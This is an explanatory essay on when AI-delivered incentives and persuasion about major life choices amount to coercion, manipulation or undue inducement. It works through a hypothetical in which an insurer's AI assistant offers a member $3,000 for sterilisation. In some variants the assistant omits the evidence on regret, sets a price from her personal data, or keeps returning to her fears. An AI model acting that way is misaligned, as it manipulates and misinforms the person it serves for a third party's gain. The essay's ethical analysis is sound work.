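# When AI-mediated incentives and persuasion become coercion over major life choices

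## What separates persuasion, incentives, manipulation and coercion?

AI-mediated influence over major life choices is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) systems to advise, persuade or reward people in decisions about childbearing, medical treatment, work and relationships. Much of it is ordinary help, such as a chatbot explaining a diagnosis or an app paying a small bonus to people who finish a course of treatment. Some of it may be coercion, which in everyday speech means making people act against their will by force or threat. Philosophers, doctors and lawyers debated how to distinguish help from coercion long before conversational AI existed, and AI researchers mostly use their terms.

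The scale is new, though. Hundreds of millions of people now encounter AI-generated content every day, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Many companies have begun to place sponsored content inside AI conversations or run AI sales agents on their websites.

### The insurer's offer

Suppose a health insurer gives its members an AI assistant, and the assistant offers one member $3,000 if she undergoes sterilisation. She asks how the surgery works and how long she would be off work. The assistant answers, she agrees, and it books the operation. The insurer will save the cost of any later pregnancy and birth. AI agents can already hold this kind of conversation and arrange services with third parties.

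Small changes to the story could change what one thinks of it:

- The member is behind on her rent, and $3,000 would clear the debt.
- If she refuses, she will lose health cover to which she is entitled.
- The assistant answers truthfully but leaves out the evidence on how many people later regret sterilisation.
- The insurer's software picked the figure of $3,000 for her alone, after analysing her personal data.

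### What each kind of influence acts on

Persuasion, broadly, is any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour by communication. Rational persuasion does this openly, with reasons and evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. If the assistant showed the member how often other contraceptives fail, and she checked the figures and found them convincing, it would have influenced her through reasons alone. Rational persuasion can still lead to a bad result. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who is persuaded by sound arguments to give a child a nutritious meal, and has no way of knowing that the child is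 allergic to an ingredient.

A nudge changes how options appear but leaves the options and their costs largely the same. Some evidence suggests, for example, that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon describes a 90% survival rate instead of the equivalent 10% fatality rate. The insurer's assistant could nudge the member by putting sterilisation at the top of a list of contraceptives.

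Defenders of nudges point out that some framing is unavoidable, since a surgeon has to present the odds one way or another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers will inevitably bump into each other, but a job candidate still isn't entitled to bump a rival out of the door on the way to the interview. The analogy counters the claim that unavoidable influence is automatically innocent, but it leaves open whether a surgeon who picks the frame for the patient's own good does anything wrong.

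An incentive changes the payoffs of a choice by attaching a benefit or penalty meant to influence it. Medical researchers often use the word more narrowly. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* (Al, Brehaut and colleagues, 2026) limits it to money whose only purpose is to motivate. That excludes reimbursement, which covers costs such as bus fares, and compensation, which makes up for time and inconvenience. In a US survey the paper cites, 97% of 610 research-ethics professionals accepted reimbursing healthy volunteers, but only 58% accepted paying them as motivation. If $400 of the member's $3,000 replaced lost wages and paid for taxis, the other $2,600 would be an incentive in the narrow sense.

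Incentives are commonly criticized as too large or too small. An undue inducement is a reward that leads people to misjudge risks or choose badly by their own standards, so the usual worry is that it is too large. Al and colleagues find that some writers also use the term for money that tempts unsuitable volunteers to hide their medical history. Others use it for a sum that people cannot resist, so that someone who would rather stay out of a trial reluctantly joins for the cash, despite understanding the risks accurately.

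Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of someone whose need puts them in a weak position, even when both sides gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) recounts an example from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who thought a merchant could fairly sell corn at a high price in a town near famine if buyers could afford it, because that was the going rate there. But he thought it unjust to charge the captain of a distressed ship £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100, although the captain is better off with the anchor than without it. When the stronger party is paying rather than selling, the unfairness lies in paying too little. Raising the insurer's offer to $30,000 would therefore weaken a charge of exploitation but strengthen a charge of undue inducement.

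Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Deception is a form of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. An assistant that told the member her operation would be easy to undo would be deceiving her. It could also manipulate her without saying anything false, for example by returning to her fear of childbirth every time she tried to think about something else. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. On their view, a manipulative attempt wrongs the person even if it fails or the choice turns out well for her.

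Coercion acts on a person's options. The victim of an armed robber who demands "your money or your life" may still reason clearly, but hands over the wallet because the robber has removed the option of keeping both. In *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (2019), Millum and Garnett separate two meanings of the word. Consent-undermining coercion is a proposal to violate someone's rights, or to fail in a duty to them, unless they comply, when they have no reasonable alternative. It makes their consent invalid. Coercion as subjection means being forced by one's circumstances to serve another's purposes, and consent given under it may still be valid. Whether a genuine offer can ever be coercive has long been disputed, and much of the dispute depends on which meaning a writer has in mind.

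### Disagreement about the borders

Real cases don't always fit these definitions neatly. Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as honest argument that leaves people authentically endorsing their new beliefs. They acknowledge that, in practice, researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. Real conversations can also mix the two. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence on the health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

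Philosophers have tried to distinguish manipulation from other kinds of influence in several ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation sets out counterexamples to each. Most people would call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though they are hard not to notice, which counts against defining manipulation as hidden influence. Defining it as any influence that doesn't work through reasons would include graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, which seems too harsh. Some philosophers treat manipulation as trickery, an attempt to plant a faulty belief, emotion or reason, but emotional blackmail needn't involve any trick. Others treat it as pressure that falls short of coercion. For example, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote an influential history of informed consent, imagined a patient who isn't convinced of a drug's merits but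 takes it because the doctor will be upset otherwise.

One can define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This covers most of the examples but doesn't explain why such different things share a name.

The choice of account has consequences for the member, yet an assistant can leave out the evidence on regret without lying to her or pressuring her. A definition of manipulation that requires lies or pressure would exclude this omission, while one based on hidden influence over her deliberation might include it. Even purely informational nudges raise this problem, because someone has to select the information.

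Coercion also has no universally agreed definition in biomedical research, and neither does undue influence, according to *Compensation of subjects for participation in biomedical research in resource-limited settings*, a discussion of practice in Malawi. In contract law, undue influence means abuse of a relationship of trust to obtain agreement, but research rules often use the phrase to mean undue inducement. The Belmont Report (1979), in which a US national commission set out principles for research on human subjects, defines coercion as an overt threat of harm that one person intentionally makes to obtain compliance. Yet it lists a threat to withdraw health services to which someone is entitled, which is very close to one version of the insurer's offer, under undue influence.

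### What valid consent requires

Consent is permission that makes an act acceptable when it would otherwise wrong the person. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult without consent may commit battery, even if the operation was a good idea. Consent covers a particular act under a particular description, so agreeing to an examination is not agreeing to surgery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists three conditions for valid consent: the person has adequate information, has the capacity to decide, and agrees voluntarily.

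Information covers the procedure, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. The person must also understand it. The Belmont Report warns that a rushed or disorganised explanation can undermine a choice just as missing information can. It makes researchers responsible for checking that people have understood, a duty that grows as the risks become more serious. Capacity is the ability to take in such information and use it to reach a decision, which illness or immaturity may limit. Voluntariness requires freedom from coercion and undue influence. The report adds that an ordinarily acceptable inducement may become undue if the person is especially vulnerable.

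Patients are usually not medical experts, but they can refuse treatment that experts recommend. This is partly for their protection, since they tend to care more than doctors do about their own good and know more about what they want from life outside the clinic. It also respects their autonomy, which is their authority over their own lives. Neither reason is a complete explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the possibility of patients refusing treatments that highly reliable algorithms or language models predict they would be glad to have had. If consent existed only to protect patients, such a prediction would be a strong reason to override the refusal. But in present medical practice, a competent patient's refusal generally stands, even when it rests on a misunderstanding that would have made their consent invalid.

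Different influences undermine different parts of consent. Deception distorts the information a person relies on, and other forms of manipulation can distort how they reason about it. Coercion makes their choice less voluntary. Exploitation is harder to classify because a well-informed, clear-headed person may knowingly accept an unfair deal.

### Why major life choices strain consent

A major life choice is a decision that is difficult or impossible to reverse, shapes much of a person's life, and is hard to judge beforehand. Sterilisation, having a child and many serious medical treatments clearly fit this definition.

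An irreversible choice lacks a safeguard that research ethics relies on. The Belmont Report says researchers should tell volunteers that they may withdraw at any time, so a person who has misjudged a study can usually stop. The member can change her mind up to the moment of the operation, but afterwards she can only try reversal surgery or fertility treatment, and either may fail.

A separate problem is that the decision is hard to judge beforehand, and better leaflets only partly solve this. Even if the assistant gave the member excellent statistics on regret, she wouldn't know whether she would be one of the people who regret the operation. She can't try out being a parent, or being unable to become one, before she decides. She has to guess what she will want in ten or twenty years, when she may have a different partner and the operation itself will have helped to shape her outlook.

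Need makes both problems worse. People often make these decisions while they are ill, frightened or short of money. If the rent is due on Friday, $3,000 has an immediate and definite value, while the possible loss is years away. People can still give valid consent in these circumstances. They regularly do so for sterilisations and amputations, even when they are poor and in a hurry, and a rule that ignored their agreement would insult them. But these decisions may require a better explanation than a flu jab does.

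### Adviser, messenger, setter

AI can play three roles in such a choice. As an adviser, it supplies information, arguments or recommendations, and what matters is how it affects the person's beliefs and reasoning. Experiments have to measure how far such conversations change personal decisions. As a messenger, AI delivers an offer that somebody else has designed. If the insurer's managers set the offer at $3,000 for every member and had the assistant pass it on, the terms are theirs, and the software is roughly like a letter that can answer questions.

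As a setter, the system itself decides who receives an offer, how large it is or when it arrives. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts and describes AI as moving from passive assistance toward proactive action. One example is a financial agent designed for efficiency that treats wealthy and economically vulnerable users differently, although nobody intended it to discriminate. The paper also predicts that responsibility will be hard to assign, since different companies may supply the model, the data and the tools that a single agent uses.

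The roles can overlap. In the basic version of the example, the assistant is a messenger when it relays the $3,000 and an adviser when it explains the surgery, so the member gets her medical information from the same source that is trying to get her to accept the offer. If the insurer's software also worked out her price, it is a setter as well, and she may not know that the figure was meant only for her.

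## Can an offer be coercive, or only a threat?

Most philosophers who have written about coercion in the last half-century think that only threats can coerce. If they are right, the insurer's $3,000 offer isn't coercive however badly the member needs the money, though it may be wrong for other reasons. Many people who oversee medical research think offers can coerce too. Millum and Garnett cite a 2012 US survey of ethics-committee members, researchers and others, in which 82% agreed that payment is coercion when volunteers feel they have no reasonable alternative to taking part.

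### Nozick's analysis of threats

The modern debate began with "Coercion", a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his conditions. Roughly, one person coerces another into not doing something if:

- the coercer wants to stop them from doing it;
- the coercer tells them, credibly, that doing it will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive than not doing it;
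- they don't do it, partly to avoid that consequence.

An armed robber meets all of these, since he wants to prevent the victim from keeping her wallet. If she refuses and walks away, he has at most attempted coercion.

A travel agent can meet these conditions without coercing anyone. The agent will withhold a holiday unless the customer pays, which makes keeping her money less attractive, and she pays partly to avoid missing the holiday. A robber and a drug company could even use the same words, "your money or your life", though the drug company might be making an offer that saves someone.

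Nozick's solution was to compare each proposal with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Refusing a threat would leave the person worse off than this baseline, while refusing an offer would not. The robber is making a threat because people normally keep both their money and their lives, and the travel agent is making an offer because people don't normally get free holidays.

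But "expected" can mean two things. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes a statistical baseline, which is what would usually happen, from a moral baseline, which is what ought to happen. In a case Nozick invented, the two baselines give different results. A slave owner beats a slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to the slave's behaviour. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave has learned to expect, but a threat compared with what he is entitled to. Nozick's answer was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which here is the moral one, because the slave would prefer not to be beaten at all.

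Under the same rule, what a person expects can count for more than what they are entitled to. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands an unpleasant favour as well. The addict has no moral claim to the drug, but would rather things went on as before, so Nozick counts the new terms as a threat.

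It isn't obvious why preferences should settle the matter. The philosopher Michael Gorr argued that if preferences count when the baselines diverge, they should count in every case. But people would prefer free electricity, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a power company's ordinary warning about an unpaid bill seems to count as a coercive threat under Gorr's test.

### Wertheimer's two conditions

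Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* (1987) remains the usual starting point on the subject, relied on the moral baseline. He and the bioethicist Franklin Miller later set two conditions for coercion that undermines consent: one party proposes to violate the other's rights or breach a duty, and the other has no reasonable alternative but to accept.

Having no good alternative doesn't by itself make a choice coerced. The robber's victim has no reasonable alternative to handing over her money, but a patient with acute appendicitis has no reasonable alternative to surgery either if his surgeon tells him he will probably die without it. As Millum and Garnett note, the surgeon could charge a fee, so that the patient too would be paying to stay alive. But provided the patient has no right to free surgery, the surgeon isn't proposing to violate his rights. If desperation alone invalidated consent,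 hardly anyone could validly consent to a life-saving operation.

Garnett's *Coercion* (2018) makes the same point with two pharmacists who each refuse to hand over urgently needed medicine unless the customer pays $50. One owns a private shop and is charging a reasonable price. The other works for a public service that must supply the medicine free, and wants a bribe. Both customers have the same options, but only the one who paid the bribe can justifiably ask for the money back on the grounds of coercion.

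The requirement that there be no reasonable alternative excludes trivial threats. Whether an alternative is reasonable also depends on what the coercer demands. The threat of a beating might leave someone no reasonable alternative to signing a contract, but not to committing a murder.

On this account, genuine offers never coerce. *Payment for research participation* (Wertheimer and Miller, 2008) concluded that paying volunteers is never coercive, although it may sometimes be an undue inducement. People have no prior right to the money, so those who decline to take part lose nothing that belonged to them. The economist Friedrich Hayek held a similar view of markets, writing in *Hayek's Response to Hamowy's Critique* that merely adding to a person's opportunities can't sensibly be called coercion.

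In his lecture slides *Coercion and Undue Inducement in Recruitment*, Wertheimer (2014) applied the argument to a vaccine trial that paid volunteers $3,000 to drink a solution containing the cholera pathogen and spend 12 days in hospital. In his view, the money didn't coerce them, just as people who take unpleasant jobs to support their families aren't coerced.

He also thought misusing the word could do harm. His example was Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a rare metabolic disorder, who died in a gene-therapy trial in 1999. The researchers had designed the treatment for newborns with an almost always fatal form, and had planned to test it on them. Others persuaded them to use adults, who could consent for themselves. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan had argued that the parents of dying infants can't give informed consent because they are "coerced by the disease of the child".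 Gelsinger's death shows that calling desperation coercion can move a risk onto somebody else, though one death doesn't prove that the original plan was better.

### A $500 discount or a $500 surcharge

Suppose the insurer drops the cash payment and instead charges the member a premium of $6,000 this year if she has the operation and $6,500 if she doesn't. The assistant could call this a $500 discount for agreeing or a $500 surcharge for refusing, and her bill would be the same under either description. Suppose also that she is half inclined to have the operation and would agree to it if paid $200. Agreeing then costs her the equivalent of $6,200, and refusing costs her $6,500.

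*Coercive Offers*, a critical discussion of the subject, sets out a formal test that the philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed in 1975. The test compares how desirable three outcomes are to the person who receives the proposal: agreeing, refusing, and what would have happened if nobody had made a proposal. The consequences of agreeing and refusing are fixed here, so the classification depends on what the member's premium would have been if the insurer had never mentioned sterilisation.

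| Premium without any proposal | Outcomes, from best to worst for her | Steiner's label |
|---|---|---|
| $6,500 | Agreeing ($6,200); refusing and no proposal tie ($6,500) | Offer |
| $6,300 | Agreeing ($6,200); no proposal ($6,300); refusing ($6,500) | "Throffer", a mixture of threat and offer |
| $6,000 | No proposal ($6,000); agreeing ($6,200); refusing ($6,500) | Threat |

The insurer's choice of word doesn't change any of this. But it can be hard to tell which row she is in. Last year's bill is one guide, unless rising medical costs would have raised everyone's premium anyway. The insurer might also have raised its list price to $6,500 just so it could advertise $500 off, in which case she wouldn't have paid $6,500 without the scheme.

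A price rise needn't be a threat, either. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that, under Nozick's baseline, a shopkeeper who merely raises prices would be making a coercive threat. Zimmerman agrees that if the customer can get a better price elsewhere, the new price is just unattractive.

On Wertheimer's account, the answer depends on which premium the member has a right to. If her contract fixes it at $6,000, or the law forbids insurers from charging people more for refusing sterilisation, the extra $500 is a threat even if the brochure calls $6,000 a discount. If the insurer may charge what it likes and owes her nothing further, both versions are offers. An advantage of this account is that a company can't change what it owes people by rewriting its price list. But nobody can tell whether the surcharge is coercive without first deciding what the insurer owes its members, which may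 be just as controversial. The same difficulty affects penalties in workplace wellness programmes.

Even if the surcharge is a threat, it may not invalidate her consent. Most people who can afford $6,000 for insurance could reasonably pay $6,500 to avoid surgery they don't want. But someone who would have to give up her insurance might have no reasonable alternative to the surgery.

### The case for coercive offers

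Critics of Wertheimer's approach think it makes coercion depend too heavily on prior judgements of right and wrong. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" may be acting properly, but it seems odd to deny that the officer is coercing someone. Zimmerman considered the old dispute over whether capitalists coerce workers who must choose between a bad job and starvation. If coercion requires a violation of rights, he argued, we have to decide whether capitalism is just before we can say whether it is coercive, "but at that point who would care?" He thought the dispute was really about freedom.

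The best-known example of a coercive offer comes from Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law. A mother can't afford the treatment that would save her child's life. A millionaire offers to pay for it, but only if she has sex with him. He didn't make the child ill and has no special duty to pay for the treatment, so on the usual rights-based view he is making an offer rather than a threat. Feinberg thought the offer still coerces her, because the millionaire arranges her options so that she must comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence. Feinberg also accepted that the offer gives her a way to save her child that she didn't have before.

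Frankfurt held that an offer can be coercive if the person making it uses their power over someone to exploit that person's dependency and need. He also required the pressure to be strong enough to move the victim to act whether or not she thought acting was reasonable. Few other philosophers have adopted this condition.

Ordinary temptation can be very strong, which is a difficulty for any account of coercion based on pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Feinberg's view would make some extremely tempting offers coercive. It would also make coercion depend on unusual fears, so the prospect of a friendly pat on the back could coerce someone who is terrified of one.

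Wertheimer replied to cases like the millionaire's partly by asking what the label "coercive" is supposed to achieve. He wrote that a hard choice that doesn't result from injustice is not coercive "in any important moral sense". He thought the millionaire's proposal could count as a threat or an offer depending on the baseline, and saw no single correct baseline. We can still condemn the millionaire on this view, but Wertheimer denied that a lack of alternatives is enough to make an agreement invalid.

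Zimmerman's theory is narrower than Feinberg's. He imagined a man who is kidnapped and abandoned on an island with two factories, where all the jobs are much worse than those on the mainland. The kidnapper owns one factory and offers him work that will keep him from starving. The owner of the other factory, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, offers the same terms. Both exploit him if the wages are unfairly low, but in Zimmerman's view only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper has kept him from the better jobs on the mainland.

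On this theory, an offer is coercive if the recipient would strongly prefer a different, feasible starting point and the person making the offer actively prevents them from having it. That person need not have caused the whole problem. Zimmerman imagined someone who removes the life jacket from a non-swimmer's boat and, after the boat capsizes, offers to rescue the victim in exchange for their life savings. He was also inclined to say that a trader who quietly buys up the world's penicillin coerces an infected customer by charging an outrageous price. If an accident had destroyed everyone else's stock, the same price would be exploitative but not coercive.

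Wertheimer's account reaches the same conclusion about the island for a different reason. The kidnapper has a duty to take the man home, so making his survival depend on factory work is a threat to breach that duty. The theories may disagree when the person making the proposal has a right to prevent the better alternative. One of Zimmerman's editors asked him about a man who steals a car and comes to depend on it for his living. Years later the owner finds the car, takes it back, and proposes to return it in exchange for an unpleasant favour. On the rights-based view this is plainly an offer, but Zimmerman admitted he wasn't sure.

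Alexander, in *Zimmerman on Coercive Wage Offers*, exploited that weakness with the example of a university that offers him $10,000 a week to teach. He would much rather write cheques on the university's bank account, but the university actively prevents this, so under Zimmerman's view its generous salary seems to count as coercive. To avoid this result, Zimmerman must distinguish preventing a better situation from merely not providing it. Alexander argued that using property rights to draw the line would bring back the moral judgements that Zimmerman wanted to leave out. Drawing it by acts and omissions, or by what would have happened if the offeror didn't exist, gave unhelpful results.

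The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the dispute may be mostly about words. In the island case, being kept away from the mainland coerces the man, and the job offer takes advantage of that. This seems right about the kidnapper, but it doesn't help much with the millionaire, who hasn't kept the mother away from anything.

### Coercion as subjection

Millum and Garnett try to explain what is bad about such offers without saying that they violate rights. They accept Wertheimer's conditions for consent-undermining coercion. A person suffers the other kind, coercion as subjection, if three conditions hold:

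- She acts because it is her only way of avoiding something that she considers unacceptably bad.
- The other party has got her to act by helping to make it true that this is her only way out. Making the offer can be enough.
- The other party's reasons for wanting her to act go beyond the reasons that move her.

A storm that forces someone to cancel a boat trip fails the second condition because it has no purposes that she could be made to serve. A charitable gift may fail the third, since giver and recipient both want the recipient to be better off. Subjection also comes in degrees. A donor who mainly wants to help but also hopes to impress a friend subjects the recipient to his will only slightly.

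Consent can remain valid because subjection is a harm to the person rather than a violation of their rights. The paper's main example is a study that gives antiretroviral drugs to people with HIV, many of whom can't get treatment elsewhere, and uses their samples to investigate immune disorders. A patient who doesn't care about the research has to serve the researchers' purposes or go without life-saving drugs. All three conditions hold, but it would be strange to call the study impermissible, because the patient gains far more from treatment than they lose by being subject to the researchers' aims.

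On this account, lowering a payment doesn't make an offer less coercive. In another example, a company offers $100 to people who live on less than a dollar a day if they join a trial of a blood-pressure drug. An ethics committee objects that $100 is coercive and asks for a much smaller sum. Millum and Garnett think the committee may be right about the coercion but has chosen the wrong remedy. Whether someone is subject to another's will depends on how bad her alternatives are, and cutting the payment doesn't improve them. Someone desperate enough to do dangerous work for a dollar is no freer than someone who holds out for $100. A $5,000 payment to college students who agree to catch influenza usually isn't coercive, because most of them could tolerate taking on more debt or doing a dull job instead.

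Millum and Garnett recommend three possible responses. Researchers can recruit people who have acceptable alternatives, although this takes benefits away from those who need them most. They can also recruit people who share the aims of the research, or make the benefits large enough to compensate for the subjection, which may mean paying more. The argument for paying more applies only to the harm that the payment itself causes by leaving people subject to the researchers' will. Millum and Garnett take no position on whether money can also offset the medical risks.

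### Objections to the two-part account

London (2019), in *Freedom From Subjection to the Will of Others*, objects that consent given under subjection isn't free. He argues that if people have a right not to be used as tools for purposes they don't share, every case of subjection violates a right, and the two kinds of coercion become one. Even without such a right, he says, consent must be free to be valid, and Millum and Garnett themselves call subjection a form of unfreedom. He also warns that ethics committees must still check payments even though genuine offers don't coerce, because a proposal presented as an offer may be a covert threat.

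Millum and Garnett (2020), in *Response to Open Peer Commentaries*, reply that a right against subjection would make the HIV study flatly wrong, which they find implausible. They add that hardly any decision is perfectly free, so a theory of consent has to specify which limits on freedom matter. They concede that some particularly egregious cases of subjection may violate rights and invalidate consent, but they give no test for identifying them. The lack of a test is a large gap if the offer is for an operation that may leave someone permanently infertile.

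Kiener (2019), in *Consent, Threats, and Offers*, imagines a researcher who blackmails a man into joining a clinical trial by threatening to report his drug crimes. The man has no right to the researcher's silence, so the threat doesn't meet Wertheimer's first condition, yet his consent seems invalid. In a variation, the police are already investigating, and the researcher offers to destroy a crucial piece of evidence if the man enrols. Although the researcher is now offering a benefit, Kiener thinks the consent is still invalid because the researcher misuses his power over the man in both cases.

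The variation is less convincing than the original case because destroying evidence is itself wrong, which may colour one's view of the whole arrangement. An insurer could create a case much like the original by finding an error in the member's old application form and promising not to report it if she has the operation. Millum and Garnett answer that blackmail is a long-standing problem for the rights-based account in general, and that their account of subjection doesn't depend on solving it. That is true, but they rely on the rights-based account to say when consent is invalid.

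Scott Anderson thinks Millum and Garnett stretch the word "coercion" too far. He would reserve it for cases in which someone intentionally removes a person's acceptable alternatives to control her, and he worries that a broader use weakens a serious accusation. Danielle Wenner objects that allowing subjection so long as the pay is good enough lets the rich dominate the poor. Millum and Garnett agree that societies should remove the poverty that makes such offers effective, but argue that researchers also need to know what to do in the meantime, when refusing to recruit poor people would deny them benefits.

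### The rent and the health cover

The member who will lose her health cover if she refuses sterilisation is the easier case. She expects the cover and is entitled to it, so Nozick and Wertheimer would call the proposal a threat, and so would Zimmerman, who starts from what would normally happen. The $3,000 adds an offer, which makes the proposal a throffer, but it doesn't cancel the threat. On Wertheimer's account, her consent is invalid if she has no reasonable alternative. An appeal that restored her cover within a day might count as a reasonable alternative, but a right to sue that took two years to enforce would be little use if she needed treatment next week.

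Nozick's and Wertheimer's accounts give different answers if she expects the cover but has no right to it. Suppose her policy has expired, and the insurer has always renewed it before but may lawfully refuse. Under Nozick's rule, the expected baseline applies because she prefers it to the moral one, as the addict does, so the proposal is still a threat. On Wertheimer's account, it becomes an offer to renew on new terms, however unpleasant. Her situation could still meet all three conditions for subjection.

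For the member who owes rent, the $3,000 is an offer on either of Nozick's baselines, because she neither expects it from her insurer nor has a right to it. Wertheimer and Miller's argument implies that her consent isn't coerced, though it may be flawed in other ways. On Feinberg's account, the offer could be coercive if she finds eviction unacceptable and sees no other way to prevent it. Zimmerman's answer would depend on how she came to owe the rent. He would consider the offer coercive if the insurer had been withholding $3,000 it owed her on a claim and now promised to pay only after the operation. Wertheimer would also consider that coercive, because the insurer would be threatening to go on breaching a duty.

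Even without the unpaid claim, her case meets Millum and Garnett's conditions if the operation is her only way to avoid an eviction she considers unacceptable. The insurer wants to avoid paying for a birth, and she wants to stay in her home. The first condition fails if she would have chosen sterilisation anyway, or if her sister would lend her the money and she would find that acceptable.

Millum and Garnett's remedies are harder to apply here than in research. The insurer could stop making the offer to members who are behind on their rent, or make it only to those who have already chosen the operation for their own reasons. Paying her $10,000 would better compensate her for being subject to the insurer's purposes, but it wouldn't show that the money is a fair exchange for her fertility. Millum and Garnett take no position on medical harms of that kind. An insurer's sales offer also doesn't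 normally go before an ethics committee, which could reject it even if the member would gain overall.

Whether an offer is coercive can also depend on who makes it. Millum and Garnett note that researchers working for a government may have duties to the local population that a private company doesn't have. If the insurer were a public body with a duty to help members who can't pay their rent, it would be withholding help it already owed her until she agreed to sterilisation. The $3,000 offer would then be a threat, and if she had no reasonable alternative, her consent would be invalid.

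## Do large rewards distort people's judgement?

An offer that coerces nobody may still lead people to choose badly. The member might know that the insurer owes her nothing and feel free to refuse, yet think less carefully about sterilisation because of the $3,000. This worry is called undue inducement. Most of the evidence comes from medical research, where ethics committees have argued for decades about how much to pay volunteers.

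### The rules on paying research volunteers

The Belmont Report describes undue influence as the offer of "an excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward or other overture". These adjectives all mean that something is wrong with the reward, but they don't specify what. The commission admitted that nobody can state precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins.

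The same idea is in the Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human subjects (US Department of Health and Human Services [HHS], 2019). It requires researchers seeking consent to give people enough opportunity to consider whether to take part and to minimise the possibility of coercion or undue influence. The regulation defines neither term. Official guidance adds that payments shouldn't be high enough to compromise a person's evaluation of the risks, and leaves each ethics committee to decide when that has happened.

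In 2019 an HHS advisory committee tried to be more exact in *Addressing Ethical Concerns Regarding Offers of Payment to Research Participants*. It proposed that payment becomes a concern when it seems likely to stop people from properly considering a study's risks and burdens, or to impair their understanding of the study. The committee imagined two volunteers for the same study. One asks questions and understands the risks, which still worry her, but she needs the money and says yes. The other is desperate for money and doesn't want to know what the risks are. The committee thought the payment unduly influenced only the second. The member who is behind on her rent could be in either position.

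### Three complaints about a large payment

People who object to a large reward may be making any of these claims:

- **It blinds people to risk.** They take the danger less seriously than they would without the money.
- **It draws mainly the poor.** People with little money end up carrying burdens that others avoid.
- **It makes people act against their own values.** They understand the risks but do something for money that they strongly object to doing.

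Any of these claims can be true without the others. The member could understand sterilisation perfectly and be no poorer than the members who refuse, yet accept $3,000 for an operation that her religion forbids. In *Randomized evaluation of trial acceptability by incentive (RETAIN)*, Halpern and Stephens-Shields (2019) call blindness to risk "undue inducement" and the disproportionate recruitment of poor people "unjust inducement". They consider these the most common and conceptually sound objections to paying volunteers. Al and colleagues think ethicists have neglected the claim about values.

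### What research-ethics professionals believe

Many of the people who apply the rules hold a much broader view of what is wrong with payment. In *Money, Coercion, and Undue Inducement*, Largent, Grady and colleagues (2012) surveyed 610 people from the database of a US research-ethics organisation, about 44% of those they reached. More than half had served on an ethics committee.

Almost all of them (91%) agreed that threatening people with harm for refusing to join a study is coercion. But 65% also agreed that a payment is coercive simply because it gets someone to take part who otherwise wouldn't, and 81% called such a payment an undue influence. Most wages would be suspect by that standard, and Largent and colleagues doubted that their respondents would apply it to a bioethicist who agrees to give a talk only because the organisers offer $1,000.

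The answers also changed when the survey described a particular person. Mary, who had lost her job, joined an early malaria-vaccine study because she felt she had "no reasonable alternative". Only 24% of respondents thought the payment had coerced her, although 82% had agreed with the same claim in general terms. Respondents were more consistent about undue influence, and 64% said it had affected Mary.

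Largent and colleagues suspect that many respondents hold research to a special standard, perhaps because they think volunteers should act from altruism, but the survey didn't test this explanation. Two of its four authors, Wertheimer and Miller, had already argued that payment never coerces, so they weren't neutral about the answers. Still, the mismatch between the general statements and Mary's case doesn't depend on their theory. The survey didn't examine which payments committees had approved, so how much these opinions affect real decisions is less clear. About half the respondents said they couldn't judge whether a payment was coercive or unduly influential without more specific guidelines.

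A narrower definition had the most support. About 98% of respondents agreed that a payment is an undue influence if it distorts how a person evaluates risks and benefits.

### Emanuel's argument from independent review

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel thinks even this worry is almost always misplaced. He argues in *Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement* (2004) that a trial which meets the other ethical requirements can't produce undue inducement, because those requirements already rule out a substantial risk of serious harm.

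He and his colleagues also made the case in the *Lancet*, and Stuart Rennie summarises their reasoning in Bioethics Today's *Unduly Induce Us, Please*. They define an undue inducement as a highly attractive offer that undermines someone's judgement and leads them to take serious risks with their fundamental interests. An ethics committee should reject any study with unreasonable risks. If it does, a volunteer who rushes to sign up for the money has still joined a reasonable study. If the committee approves a dangerous study, cutting the payment won't make the study acceptable, because it would be wrong to run it even with unpaid volunteers.

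Rennie points out that Emanuel's view seems to allow researchers to offer "whopping big sums of cash" for low- and moderate-risk studies. Emanuel's supporters could accept that, since people take well-paid jobs all the time.

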